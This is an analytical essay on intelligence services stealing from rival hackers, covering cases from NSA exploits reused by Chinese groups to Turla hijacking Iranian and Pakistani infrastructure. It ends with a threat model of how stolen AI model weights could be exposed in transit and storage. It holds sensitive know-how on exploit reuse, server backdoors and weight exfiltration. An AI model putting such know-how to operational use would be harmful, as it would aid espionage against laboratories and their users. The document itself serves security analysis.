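The evidence that Chinese hackers used these tools before the leak is very strong. The evidence that Buckeye rebuilt its exploit from recorded network traffic is fairly strong, but the evidence about where it recorded that traffic is weaker. It is well established that Jian was copied from an NSA exploit, but how the hackers obtained the original is unresolved.

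### Public release and patches

A rival that captures an exploit has reason to use it sparingly, because a victim who finds it may get the flaw fixed. Symantec named victims of Bemstour in only five places. The Shadow Brokers gave the NSA's exploits to everyone, including people with no reason to use them sparingly. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world, and NotPetya followed in June. The two attacks caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). Most of WannaCry's victims could have installed a patch, but none existed when Buckeye attacked in 2016, and APT31 may have had Jian for more than two years before Microsoft fixed the flaw.

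Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the Shadow Brokers released the exploit. In January 2017 the group had posted a file list showing that it had the NSA's Windows exploits. Microsoft then cancelled its February patches and combined them with March's, which included fixes for several of the exploits. The timing suggests that someone had warned the company. WannaCry could still spread because many computers didn't have the patch.

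Once a flaw is patched, an exploit for it works only on computers whose owners haven't installed the patch. This hurts a spy more than a criminal, because a spy wants particular computers, often well-protected ones, while a criminal can make money from any that remain vulnerable. Someone compiled a new copy of Bemstour eleven days after Microsoft patched the second of the two flaws it exploited, so its developers may still have expected to find unpatched computers.

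When Lockheed Martin reported Jian, the resulting fix also stopped EpMe from working on updated computers. The NSA would have lost EpMe a month later anyway, when the Shadow Brokers published it, but even without that leak, the agency would have lost it because of the Chinese copy.

### Coruna

In a more recent case, powerful exploits passed between users after patches had been released. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a collection of 23 iPhone exploits that Google saw three different users deploy during 2025. In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of it in targeted attacks. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group put it on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

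In January 2024, Apple fixed the main browser flaw that Google recovered from the first attacks, more than a year before Google saw anyone use it. Even so, people continued to fall victim to the kit. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) links more than 480 advertising domains to an operation that was still sending exploits from Coruna and a similar kit to iPhones in over 47 countries that November. Google warns that the kit's techniques can be combined with newly discovered flaws, so the kit will keep some of its value despite the patches.

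The Coruna iPhone hacking kit may be American. Kaspersky's *Coruna* found that one of the kit's exploits was an updated version of one used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that infected iPhones at Kaspersky and that Russian authorities blamed on the NSA. In *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data*, Jacobs reports that Rocky Cole, a former NSA employee who co-founded the security company iVerify, thinks the kit was very likely built for or sold to an American customer. Cole bases this on its English-speaking authors and its resemblance to tools previously linked to the US government. The US government hasn't confirmed any of this.

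Google says it is unclear how the kit changed hands, but suspects a market in "second hand" exploits. A sale seems more likely than capture during an attack. Kaspersky found that the kernel exploits, which attack the core of the iPhone's software, all came from the same source code, and that somebody had updated them after Triangulation's discovery. That person probably had the developers' files, which a recording of an attack wouldn't provide. The Chinese criminals also once deployed a test version that still contained its internal names. At least the later users could still have captured the kit while it was in use, since Kaspersky itself downloaded and decrypted all its components from websites that were still serving them.

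Exploits may also be stolen before they are sold. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes how Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from his employer over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. MeriTalk reports that on the day of his sentencing in February 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian broker called Operation Zero for acquiring at least eight such tools. Operation Zero had resold them to at least one unauthorised user, according to the notice reproduced in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale of U.S. Government*.

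The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention Coruna, the possibly American kit that a suspected Russian group was using in 2025. If Williams was the source, an insider's theft and a broker's sales would explain how the kit spread without one intelligence service capturing it from another.

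## Traces that researchers found on hackers' servers

Outsiders learned about the stolen NSA exploits by comparing pieces of malware. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu searched Kaspersky's past investigations for signs that one service had broken into another's servers. They presented their findings at a conference in Madrid on 4 October 2017.

The researchers could not see passive collection, so they could look only for active collection, and could find it only where the collector had left traces. The intruders they found may therefore have been more careless than most.

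The researchers came closest to seeing a tap in a case involving ProjectSauron, a very capable hacking group whose implants emailed stolen data to its operators. The emails were supposed to go through a mail server in Chile that belonged to a large American company. The company let the researchers check the server, which refused mail for outside addresses, so the stolen data should never have arrived. Either someone had secretly altered the server before they looked, or the hackers were copying the emails from a cable on the way to Chile. The researchers warn that unlucky timing may explain what they found. If there was a tap, ProjectSauron was using it to collect data it had stolen itself, not data stolen by another service.

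### The image on Crouching Yeti's control panel

Crouching Yeti, a group linked to Russia and also known as Energetic Bear, spied mainly on industrial and machinery companies. It ran its implants from ordinary websites it had hacked. On these sites it installed a control panel, a page where its operators logged in to manage the stolen data. In March 2014 Kaspersky noticed that somebody had briefly added an image to one of these pages. The image was a single pixel, too small to notice, but an operator's browser would still fetch it from a computer at a Chinese internet address. Whoever controlled that computer could record the operator's internet address, the time of the visit and some details of the browser.

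The Chinese address is weak evidence against China, because the computer there seemed to be another hacked machine. In The Daily Beast's *The Murky World of Spies Hacking Other Spies*, Raiu calls it a false flag, a clue planted to mislead investigators, and points out that nobody could make money from interfering with the panel.

That makes an ordinary criminal unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a security company. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu mention that an "overzealous" company might keep secret access to hackers' servers, and an image that identifies operators would be as useful to researchers or the police as to a spy. The image is good evidence that somebody wanted to identify Crouching Yeti's operators, but it doesn't show that anybody took the files they had stolen, since anyone who could edit the panel could probably read those files without the image.

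### The backdoor on NetTraveler's main server

NetTraveler, a group probably based in China, spied on organisations in Russia, Mongolia and other countries. Kaspersky obtained a copy of the disk from the group's main server, which the hackers used to store tools and as a relay. A small backdoor among their scripts was called svchost.exe, the name of a normal Windows program. It waited for a connection on port 31337, a number that hackers read as "elite", and ran any code it received.

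The researchers think another party installed the backdoor, because NetTraveler's operators already had direct access to the server and didn't need one. Raiu told The Daily Beast that whoever installed it probably wanted to identify the hackers and their victims and use the stolen data. "That backdoor is super unusual and we never saw it again," he said.

NetTraveler could still have installed the backdoor itself as a spare way in, though the researchers consider this less likely. A security researcher or a passing criminal could also have installed it. The backdoor didn't require a password, so anyone who found the open port and worked out the format could have taken control of the server. A disciplined collector, as the researchers describe one, would have protected its access from others. On the other hand, somebody wrote the backdoor in assembly language, which is slow and difficult to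 work in, and hid it inside an otherwise empty program, probably to confuse analysts or get past simple antivirus software. A second party was probably on the server, but the evidence that it was an intelligence service is weak, and nobody has shown that it copied any files.

### One website, two groups

The third find began with a mistaken attribution by Kaspersky. In June 2016 the company discovered a zero-day exploit for Adobe's Flash Player and named the attacks that used it Operation Daybreak. It attributed these attacks and an earlier discovery, Operation Erebus, to a group it called ScarCruft, first in *CVE-2016-4171* (2016) and then in *Operation Daybreak* (2016). It did so partly because both operations used the same hacked server and had similar targets.

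A year later Guerrero-Saade and Raiu concluded that two groups had hacked the same website. DarkHotel had used it for Daybreak since April 2016, and ScarCruft had used it for Erebus from 26 May. Daybreak used deceptive emails and the new exploit, mostly against Chinese targets. Erebus focused on South Korea. ScarCruft planted an older exploit on websites its targets were likely to visit, such as the news site Daily NK. It had copied that exploit from earlier attacks that installed FinFisher, a commercial spying program.

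The study contradicts itself about Daybreak, however. One sentence still credits the operation to ScarCruft, in almost the same words as Kaspersky's 2016 reports, so the authors probably reused the old text and forgot to correct it. The confusion continued in 2019, when Kaspersky's *ScarCruft continues to evolve, introduces Bluetooth harvester* again treated Daybreak as ScarCruft's work. MITRE, whose catalogue of hacking groups is a standard reference, still links ScarCruft to both operations.

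Every account attributes Erebus to ScarCruft. Daybreak was probably the work of DarkHotel, because the 2017 study, the only one of these sources to raise the possibility that two groups might have used the website, also reports that Daybreak's malware overlapped with DarkHotel's. But Kaspersky has never clearly settled the attribution in public. If ScarCruft is North Korean, as MITRE says, and DarkHotel is South Korean, as many researchers believe, Kaspersky had mistaken groups from two hostile states for a single group.

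"Walking in Your Enemy's Shadow" suggests that ScarCruft may have watched DarkHotel's attacks and followed it onto the website. The dates fit, but two groups can also find the same badly protected website independently. Nothing published shows that ScarCruft took any data or tools from DarkHotel, so this may not have been fourth-party collection.

### What shared code, servers and victims prove

Researchers try to distinguish attribution from clustering, which means grouping attacks that seem to come from the same hackers. Both usually begin with something that two attacks have in common, and any such overlap is harder to interpret when services steal from each other.

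**Shared code** proves that two sets of programmers had access to the same code, usually because they were colleagues. Researchers connected the WannaCry ransomware to Lazarus, a North Korean group, largely because the group's programmers kept reusing code from their old programs. But programmers can also get code from a leak. In 2015 somebody published the source code of the spying software that HackingTeam, a Milan company, sold to governments. A group that Kaspersky calls Dancing Salome then used the software against foreign ministries, think tanks and Ukraine. HackingTeam put a customer number in every copy so that it could trace leaks, and Dancing Salome's copies contained the number that the company's engineers used for demonstrations. Kaspersky concluded that the group wasn't a customer and had probably built its copies from the leaked code.

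A shared server proves only that two groups could get into the same machine, and a shared commercial service proves even less. In 2014 DarkHotel used an obscure company that provides internet names for servers, and in 2016 Lazarus used the same company. The researchers think Lazarus got the idea from DarkHotel, but Lazarus could have found the company by itself.

**Shared victims** are the weakest evidence, because important people attract several services. Kaspersky's 2019 report describes a Russian victim who had visited North Korea. DarkHotel infected the victim's computer in March 2018, followed by malware called Konni in April and ScarCruft in September. Seongsu Park, a researcher at Kaspersky, took this as a sign that "one group regularly lurks in the shadow of the other", but the visits to North Korea would explain the overlap just as well. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu also saw advanced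 implants protecting religious figures from hostile governments' hackers, probably without the figures' knowledge, so an implant's owner isn't always attacking the victim.

### An example

Suppose one intelligence service spies on embassies and stores its implant on a command-and-control server. A second service breaks into the server and installs a backdoor. It then uses the server to put the first service's implant on a shipping company's computers, copies the company's files and withdraws. The shipping company calls in investigators.

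| Clue | Where it is | Whom it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The implant's code | The company's computers | The first thief, wrongly |
| The server's address | The company's network records | The first thief, wrongly |
| The choice of a shipping company | A list of the first thief's other victims | Perhaps somebody else |
| The commands and working hours | The company's computers | The collector, unless it imitates the first thief |
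| The backdoor | The server's disk | A second party, but not which one |
| Connections from the collector's machines | Traffic to and from the server | The collector, if someone already knows those machines |

The two clues that are easiest to find are misleading. The last two are the most useful, but investigators can't see them from the company's network. They would need a copy of the server's disk, as Kaspersky had for NetTraveler, or a view of the traffic around the server, which is how Black Lotus Labs caught Turla on Pakistani servers. If a collector copied the implant and ran it from its own new server, only the code would point to the first thief, and investigators might be able to trace who had rented the server.

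### Why the authors still think groups can be told apart

Guerrero-Saade and Raiu regard a collector that attacks others while posing as the service it steals from as an extreme case, because few services have the access to do it. They don't think every attack might be a false flag, despite the "attribution hell" in their talk's title. Martijn Grooten of Virus Bulletin, which organised the conference, also wrote in *VB2017 paper* (2017) that the researchers had made clear their examples didn't make attribution entirely impossible.

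A thief rarely copies everything. Dancing Salome had HackingTeam's code but couldn't use the whole system effectively, and set up its own servers. DarkHotel and ScarCruft shared a website, but SecurityWeek's *Attribution Hell* lists their targets, exploits and types of attack as ways to distinguish them. ScarCruft also used destructive malware against South Korean institutions in 2017, which researchers had never seen DarkHotel do. Several independent differences are hard to fake at once, so a researcher who follows a group for years has a good chance of noticing when somebody else is using its tools.

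The authors are much more doubtful about naming governments. They think private companies can cluster attacks but shouldn't go further on technical evidence alone. Intelligence agencies can, they think, because they also have informants, intercepts and other sources, such as the Dutch pictures of the people entering Cozy Bear's room. Clustering can also fail, as it did in 2016, when Kaspersky had the malware, the website and the victims and still mistook two groups for one.

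Kaspersky was also involved in the most disputed case of fourth-party collection, and the first newspaper report about it appeared the day after the talk. A company in that position benefits if people distrust attribution. But Kaspersky's researchers had been making similar arguments for years, as they note in *The Festive Complexities of SIGINT-Capable Threat Actors* (2017), so they didn't invent them in response to the newspapers. Their affiliation matters more when judging the evidence. The researchers published a digital fingerprint of the NetTraveler backdoor, so anyone who has the file can confirm that it is the same one, but readers have to take Kaspersky's word for the image on Crouching Yeti's panel.

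### Hackers who published everything

Collectors don't have to be states. Around 10 June 2025, two people calling themselves Saber and cyb0rg copied the contents of a virtual machine on a hacker's workstation and of a server he used for deceptive emails. They described the files in *APT Down* (2025), an article in the hacker magazine Phrack. According to Intel 471's *The Phrack leak* (2025), the magazine released the article in print at the DEF CON convention on 8 August. Anyone could download the files, which totalled 8.9 gigabytes according to SC Media's *Alleged Kimsuky data exposed by hackers*.

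The operator had been spying on South Korea and Taiwan. His files included records of an attack on South Korea's military counterintelligence command, the source code of the South Korean foreign ministry's email system, and signs that he could access an internal government network. He had stolen some of this material, so Saber and cyb0rg were doing a form of fourth-party collection when they took it, although the usual definition requires the collector to be an intelligence service.

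Saber and cyb0rg handled their find very differently from the agencies that found INTOLERANT. Phrack's staff say that warnings went to the South Korean counterintelligence command from 16 June and to other South Korean bodies in July, and that only anonymous people replied. Saber and cyb0rg write that they wanted to give the victims time to change their passwords. They gave the operator no warning, and published passwords of his that still worked that morning. Publication showed the victims what he had taken, but it also let any intelligence service read the files without hacking anybody, and perhaps log in to his accounts.

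Saber and cyb0rg believe the operator belonged to Kimsuky, a North Korean state group. But he translated error messages into Chinese, and his internet address shared a security certificate with about 1,100 others, over 90 per cent of them in China and Hong Kong. The article discusses this possibility in a section titled "Is KIM Chinese?" ("Kim" is their name for him). DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* describes a "hybrid operation" that was attributed to North Korea but used Chinese resources, and suggests that it could have benefited both countries. Researchers couldn't be sure which country he worked for, even though they had his passwords, a picture of his desktop and about 20,000 entries from his browsing history, far more than they get from most victims' computers.

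It is also unclear whether Saber and cyb0rg are who they claim to be. They present themselves as artists who hack for neither money nor politics, and they accuse Kimsuky of greed and of serving its leaders' political agenda. Nothing published contradicts this self-description, but the only evidence for it is their own account. A state that wanted to expose a rival's operator without revealing its own access could publish his files under invented names, as many people suspect Russia did with the Shadow Brokers.

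## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below covers only cases where the collector was, or may have been, an intelligence service, so it leaves out Saber and cyb0rg. It also omits the infections that Turla took over from criminals. It leaves out the website that DarkHotel and ScarCruft both hacked because nobody has shown that either group took anything from the other. A few of the fourteen remaining cases may not be fourth-party collection either, but they help to show the limits of the evidence.

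| Case | Collector | First thief | What the collector got or saw | Route | How long | How it became known | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurdish keyloggers | NSA | Probably a Kurdish party in Iraq | Passwords, chats, documents | Intercepted email | At least several days in late 2007 | Snowden files | Strong |
| South Korea | NSA | South Korea | Files from North Korean officials | Servers receiving the files | Unknown | Snowden files | Moderate: one insider's account |
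| Captured zero-day | NSA | Unnamed | An exploit | Intercepted traffic | Unknown | Snowden files | Moderate: same insider, few details |
| BYZANTINE CANDOR | NSA | Chinese military hackers | Future targets, stolen files, source code | Hackers' own machines | Unknown | Snowden files | Strong |
| INTOLERANT | NSA, GCHQ, CSE | Unknown, probably a state | Stolen email | Satellite link | From March 2010 or earlier | Snowden files | Strong, except on who the thief was |
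| Territorial Dispute | NSA | About 45 suspected operations | Traces of rivals' malware | Scripts on computers the NSA had hacked | 2007 to about 2013 | Shadow Brokers leak | Very strong for looking, none for theft |
| Kaspersky | Israel | Russia, according to US officials | NSA tools, or searches for NSA secrets | Break-in at Kaspersky | Months, until 2015 | Kaspersky found the intruders; officials talked | Very strong for the break-in, weak to moderate for Russia's theft |
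| Cozy Bear | Netherlands | Russia's SVR | Break-ins in progress, operators' faces | Hackers' network and a camera | One to two and a half years | Officials talked | Fairly strong |
| Turla and Iran | Russia's FSB | Iranian hackers | Files, keys, code, access to victims | Control panels, operators' machines | About 18 months | Symantec, then two governments | Very strong |
| Turla and Pakistan | Russia's FSB | Storm-0156 | Implants, access to victims, probably stolen files | Servers, then operators' machines | About two years | Microsoft and Black Lotus Labs | Very strong |
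| Buckeye | China | NSA | An exploit and a backdoor | Probably recorded traffic | In use from March 2016 | Comparison with leaked NSA tools | Very strong for use, fairly strong for the route |
| Jian | China | NSA | An exploit | Unknown | In use by 2015, probably | Comparison with leaked NSA tools | Very strong for copying, none for the route |
| Crouching Yeti | Unknown | Russia-linked hackers | Probably operators' logins | Image on a control panel | Briefly, in March 2014 | Kaspersky | Moderate |
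| NetTraveler | Unknown | Hackers probably based in China | Unknown | Backdoor on the main server | Unknown | Kaspersky | Moderate for an intruder, weak for a spy service |

### Where the first thieves were weak

Servers and the networks behind them are the most common weak point. In seven of the fourteen cases, the collector got into the hackers' own infrastructure. In four of those seven (BYZANTINE CANDOR, Cozy Bear and both Turla cases), the collector also reached the machines or network where the operators worked. Four more collectors copied traffic, counting Buckeye, which may have got its exploit that way.

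Of the first 11 Pakistani servers that Black Lotus Labs linked to Turla, it could match eight to malware samples or public reports, so Turla may have found most of them the way researchers did. Moving to new servers didn't necessarily keep Turla out. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that the Pakistani hackers had used some servers for a long time before Turla arrived, but began using others only when Turla was installing its tools there. Turla may have been following the hackers from one server to the next.

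Carelessness explains only some of the cases. The Kurdish party sent its stolen data by ordinary email, but the INTOLERANT hackers worked hard to hide theirs and still lost it. The NSA may have lost its exploits by using them, and better protected servers wouldn't have prevented that.

Both skilled and weak services lost material. The United States, Russia and China each appear in the table as both collector and first thief, so skill at stealing from other hackers evidently doesn't protect a service from theft. The Intercept reports that the Territorial Dispute team at first concentrated on Chinese and Russian groups, which suggests that the NSA wasn't looking only for easy victims.

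Skill may still reduce the damage. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu describe how ProjectSauron, the group whose emails vanished on the way to Chile, learned from other services' mistakes. It avoided reusing servers, internet addresses, tools and encryption keys from one victim to the next, so discovering one operation would reveal little about the others. Nobody has published a case of another service stealing from ProjectSauron, although a theft by cable tapping would probably leave nothing to publish.

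### What the collectors did

Collectors copied data or tools in at least nine of the cases. In five of the nine they also used the first thief's tools, and only Turla is known to have taken over that thief's victims.

Warnings to victims were rarer. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu expected this, because an agency that values collection above defence would rather let an intrusion succeed than reveal its access. The clearest exceptions are the Netherlands and Israel, which both warned the United States, an ally whose own secrets were at stake. In the BYZANTINE CANDOR and INTOLERANT cases, there is no record of a warning reaching most of the victims outside the United States.

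The table may make warnings look more common than they are. A warning involves people outside the operation, and officials who knew of the Dutch and Israeli warnings later talked to newspapers. A collector that tells nobody is less likely to appear in the table.

### Whether the first thief knew

No case includes good evidence that the first thief knew about the collector while the access lasted. The NSA and Britain judged in a joint advisory (NSA, 2019) that the Iranians almost certainly didn't know, and Cozy Bear seems to have noticed nothing even while the Americans were cutting off its servers. In the Pakistani case, Black Lotus Labs recorded contacts between Turla and one of the hackers' servers over a span of almost 22 months. The hackers probably wouldn't have kept using that server if they had known about Turla, unless they were deceiving it.

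Some American analysts suspected deception in the Russian memos that reportedly came from the Dutch. The image planted on Crouching Yeti's panel was there only briefly, so somebody may have spotted it, although whoever planted it could have removed it themselves.

The operations whose length is known were long. SC World reports that Turla's Iranian campaign lasted 18 months, and the Dutch may have watched Cozy Bear for even longer. Long operations are probably overrepresented, as are cases where the service being spied on didn't notice, because a collector that is removed after a day gets little and leaves little for investigators to find.

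### Seeing, copying and using

A report that one service "got" another's secrets can mean that it saw the rival had certain material, that it copied the material, or that it became able to use it. A service can see that the material exists without copying it, and can copy it without being able to use it.

A service can warn others about a rival's operation after only seeing it. The Dutch could tell the Americans where Cozy Bear's servers were without copying any stolen files, and Israel could describe what it had seen inside Kaspersky. In both cases, the published evidence of seeing is much stronger than the evidence of copying, although the Dutch may have copied Russian memos too. The NSA could learn from a match in Territorial Dispute that a rival was on a computer, but not what the rival had taken. The image on Crouching Yeti's panel could at most identify operators. Nobody knows whether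 the owner of the NetTraveler backdoor even looked at anything.

In the Kurdish, Korean, BYZANTINE CANDOR and INTOLERANT cases, the NSA copied data. A service can use readable documents as soon as it has copied them, and analysts were soon writing reports from the INTOLERANT emails. A service can also copy encrypted data that it can't yet read, as the NSA did with the WIDOWKEY hackers' data.

With tools, going from copying to using can be much harder. The NSA, Buckeye, APT31 and Turla all managed it, but Turla also needed the Iranians' keys, and Buckeye needed a zero-day of its own. Even then, according to Symantec, the first version of Buckeye's tool worked only on 32-bit Windows computers. Six months later an improved version could attack 64-bit computers too, but on those it installed a program of Buckeye's own instead of the NSA's backdoor. Perhaps Buckeye had captured only a 32-bit copy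 of the backdoor.

The 2015 HackingTeam leak gave everyone the same files, so the groups that reused them can be compared. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu found that DarkHotel was using one of the company's exploits within days. The full spying system was harder to run because it had several levels of implant and a central server to produce them. Dancing Salome seems to have managed only the simplest implant. How soon a copied tool becomes useful depends heavily on whether it works alone or needs the rest of a system.

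### Why fourteen cases don't give a rate

Suppose that every case of fourth-party collection has the same chance, *p*, of becoming public. If *K* cases are known, the true number is roughly

*N* = *K* / *p*.

Fourteen cases are known, but nobody knows what share of all cases becomes public. If half do, the true number would be 28, and if one in a hundred does, it would be 1,400. Calculating how often hacking operations are stolen from would also require the number of operations that somebody could have stolen from, which is unknown too.

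Dividing the five NSA thefts in the Snowden files by the 45 signatures in Territorial Dispute gives a nearly meaningless 11 per cent. The signatures include American and allied tools and probably exclude the Kurdish party's commercial keylogger, and the five thefts are only those described in documents that journalists chose to publish.

In reality *p* also varies widely with the method and the country. Security companies can find a backdoor on a server but not a tap on a cable. All three cases in which a collector definitely intercepted traffic come from the Snowden files. Eight of the fourteen cases depend on leaks from the NSA. Six come directly from its files, and researchers recognised the other two by comparing Chinese tools with leaked NSA ones. If a Chinese or Russian agency had suffered such a leak, the table might look very different.

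Public reporting also lags years behind the practice. NSA staff were reading about fourth-party collection in 2008, in SIDToday's *'4th Party Collection'*. Almost twelve years later, Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* described Turla's Iranian operation as probably the first publicly known case of one state's hackers taking over another's infrastructure to reach more victims.

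Security companies' choices also affect the count. They sell some findings privately, and Guerrero-Saade and Raiu imagine a company that recognises a client government's malware on another customer's network and quietly stops investigating. What a company finds also depends on whom it is already watching. Black Lotus Labs found Turla because it was tracking the Pakistani hackers, and groups that are easy to track are probably also easier to steal from.

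No one company saw all of Turla's takeovers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* says Microsoft's 2024 report showed the practice to be far more extensive than people had thought. Failed attempts are even harder to count, because a collector that can't get into a server, or abandons the target as too much work, leaves almost nothing to find.

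Microsoft's description of these takeovers as "unusual" but not unique is the closest thing to an estimate. It says that even Turla more commonly gets into networks by breaking into servers and edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls that connect a network to the internet. Microsoft can see a wide range of infected computers, so its judgement carries some weight. But that judgement concerns takeovers, which leave traces on those computers, and does not cover services that only copy passing traffic.

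Buchanan's work on hacking between states is more helpful on motives. In the Vice extract from his book, he applies the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to another. A few well-documented break-ins are enough to show that states can misread each other in this way, but not how often they steal from each other's hackers.

### Whether a stolen secret will be stolen again

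Fourth-party collection may happen often, but these cases don't show that every stolen secret will be stolen again. At least five states, not all in one alliance, seem to have stolen from or spied on other services' hackers: the United States, Israel, the Netherlands, Russia and China. Israel's case depends on the disputed Russian theft. Around 2010, the NSA did this as ordinary work, with a dedicated team and automated processing. A service that keeps stolen material on connected machines therefore has reason to expect other services to try to reach it, and can't assume that it would notice.

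The conclusion doesn't follow even if the premise is true. Almost every case is in the table because somebody stole from a first thief or got close enough to do so. To learn how often stolen secrets are stolen again, researchers would need to list thefts without knowing what happened afterwards, then follow each one. No such list exists. It would include the Joint Strike Fighter designs that hackers took in 2007. Nothing published shows that another service took the designs from those hackers. There may have been no second theft, or it may have stayed secret.

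Breaking into an operation also doesn't guarantee obtaining a particular secret. Collectors mostly took what they happened to find, and Turla left some of the available Pakistani servers alone. The NSA could read what South Korea collected from a few North Korean officials, but that doesn't mean it could read everything South Korea had stolen.

A very valuable secret might be at more or less risk than these cases suggest. An agency might build new tools to reach it, which it probably wouldn't do for ordinary stolen email. But the first thief would also have more reason to guard it and keep it off connected machines. None of the fourteen cases is known to have involved several services competing for one secret whose value they all understood, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

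## How stolen model weights could be exposed inside the thief state's networks

Several intelligence services would recognise the value of a leading AI model's weights, the numbers the model learns during training. Anyone who has all the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or the safeguards it imposes on customers. A state that stole the weights would then have to keep them from other states.

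### Whether any state has stolen weights

As of December 2026 there is no public evidence that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. In February 2026 Google said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat (APT) groups. At the end of September, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of weight theft had come to light. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had just asked five American companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, so Congress presumably did not already have a list.

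Model weights have also leaked without state hacking. RAND, an American research organisation, counts one leak, and arguably two, in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had given its weights to outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

The closest recent evidence comes from a Google report of September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, a Chinese state group that Google calls UNC6508 sought unpublished AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes how criminals broke into a health-sector organisation, stole its AI models and demanded a ransom. The stolen models were not frontier models, but the two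 cases show that spies and criminals now look for this kind of material.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no state has succeeded. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. A laboratory might also fail to notice a theft or choose not to announce it.

Much of what politicians call AI theft is distillation, in which a company asks someone else's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). ITmedia reports that one campaign against Google used more than 100 million prompts. Another White House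 accusation concerned Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. China rejects claims that its developers have used distillation unfairly, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

A company that distils a model never holds the original weights. It ends up with a different model, which typically performs much worse than the original, according to Brown, Rivera and colleagues' *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). There may also be nothing left for another state to steal if the company releases its model's weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

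### How well the laboratories are protected

RAND's report is the usual starting point for judging whether a state could steal weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 kinds of attack, from guessed passwords to military takeover. They then described five levels of security, each defined by whom it would probably stop:

| Level | Whom it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
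| 2 | Most professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state services |
| 5 | Most operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

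Later assessments aren't much more reassuring. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. This was one person's guess, since the laboratories don't publish their levels. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, but its policy didn't require them to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China steals an American company's weights early in 2027. They found this plausible, but the scenario doesn't provide a measured probability.

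Together, these sources suggest that a leading state would have a good chance of stealing model weights if it made this a priority. They offer much less evidence about whether any state has decided to try, or how long it could keep the stolen weights to itself.

### From the laboratory to the cluster

Stolen weights would have to pass through several places before the thief could use them. Other services could look for them at each one with the NSA's methods.

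| Where the weights are | What a collector might get | Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief's foothold in the laboratory | The original weights, if the foothold reaches them | Victim stealing or sharing | The laboratory's own defences |
| Relays on the way out | Weights in transit | Passive acquisition | Encryption and missing pieces |
| Staging server | A complete copy, perhaps for a few days | Active acquisition | Finding the server in time |
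| Storage in the thief state | A complete copy | Active acquisition | The machine may not be on the internet |
| The computing cluster that runs the model | A usable copy, or users' questions and answers | Active acquisition, or passive for the questions and answers | Limits on outgoing data |
| Copies at other agencies, companies and contractors | More complete copies | Active acquisition, or passive while copies are travelling | Depends on the weakest holder |

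Repurposing comes afterwards, when the collector runs the copied model.

The staging server may be the easiest place to find a whole model outside the laboratory. Hackers who take the weights out in pieces, through different relays, need a machine to reassemble them on. That machine is probably rented or hacked, and in a country the thief doesn't control. Deleting the weights from it promptly would protect them, but the hackers would first want to be sure that everything had arrived safely.

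Stolen weights may still be exposed after the thief brings them home. The NSA has traced stolen files to machines used by the Chinese military's own hackers. The thief can keep the weights encrypted in storage and hold the key elsewhere, but a cluster normally has to decrypt them to run the model. RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, but in mid-2024 RAND didn't consider it ready for this job.

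A tap on the connections of the cluster running the stolen model would capture questions and answers but not the weights, which stay on the cluster. A collector could still learn from it that the state had the model, which agencies were using it and what they wanted to know. Some governments might value that information more than a copy of the weights.

Extra copies create risk even if the main one is safe. RAND lists finding a less secure copy of sensitive data as a standard way around a security system, and notes that the thief can then ignore the defences around the original.

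### How long a copy takes

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, or individual weights, and each takes up one byte. The model is then 1 terabyte (TB), which is 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to send it is

time = size in bits ÷ bits sent per second.

At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), that takes about 22 hours, and at 1 Mbit/s it takes about 93 days. A 100-kilobyte exploit would take less than a second at the slower rate.

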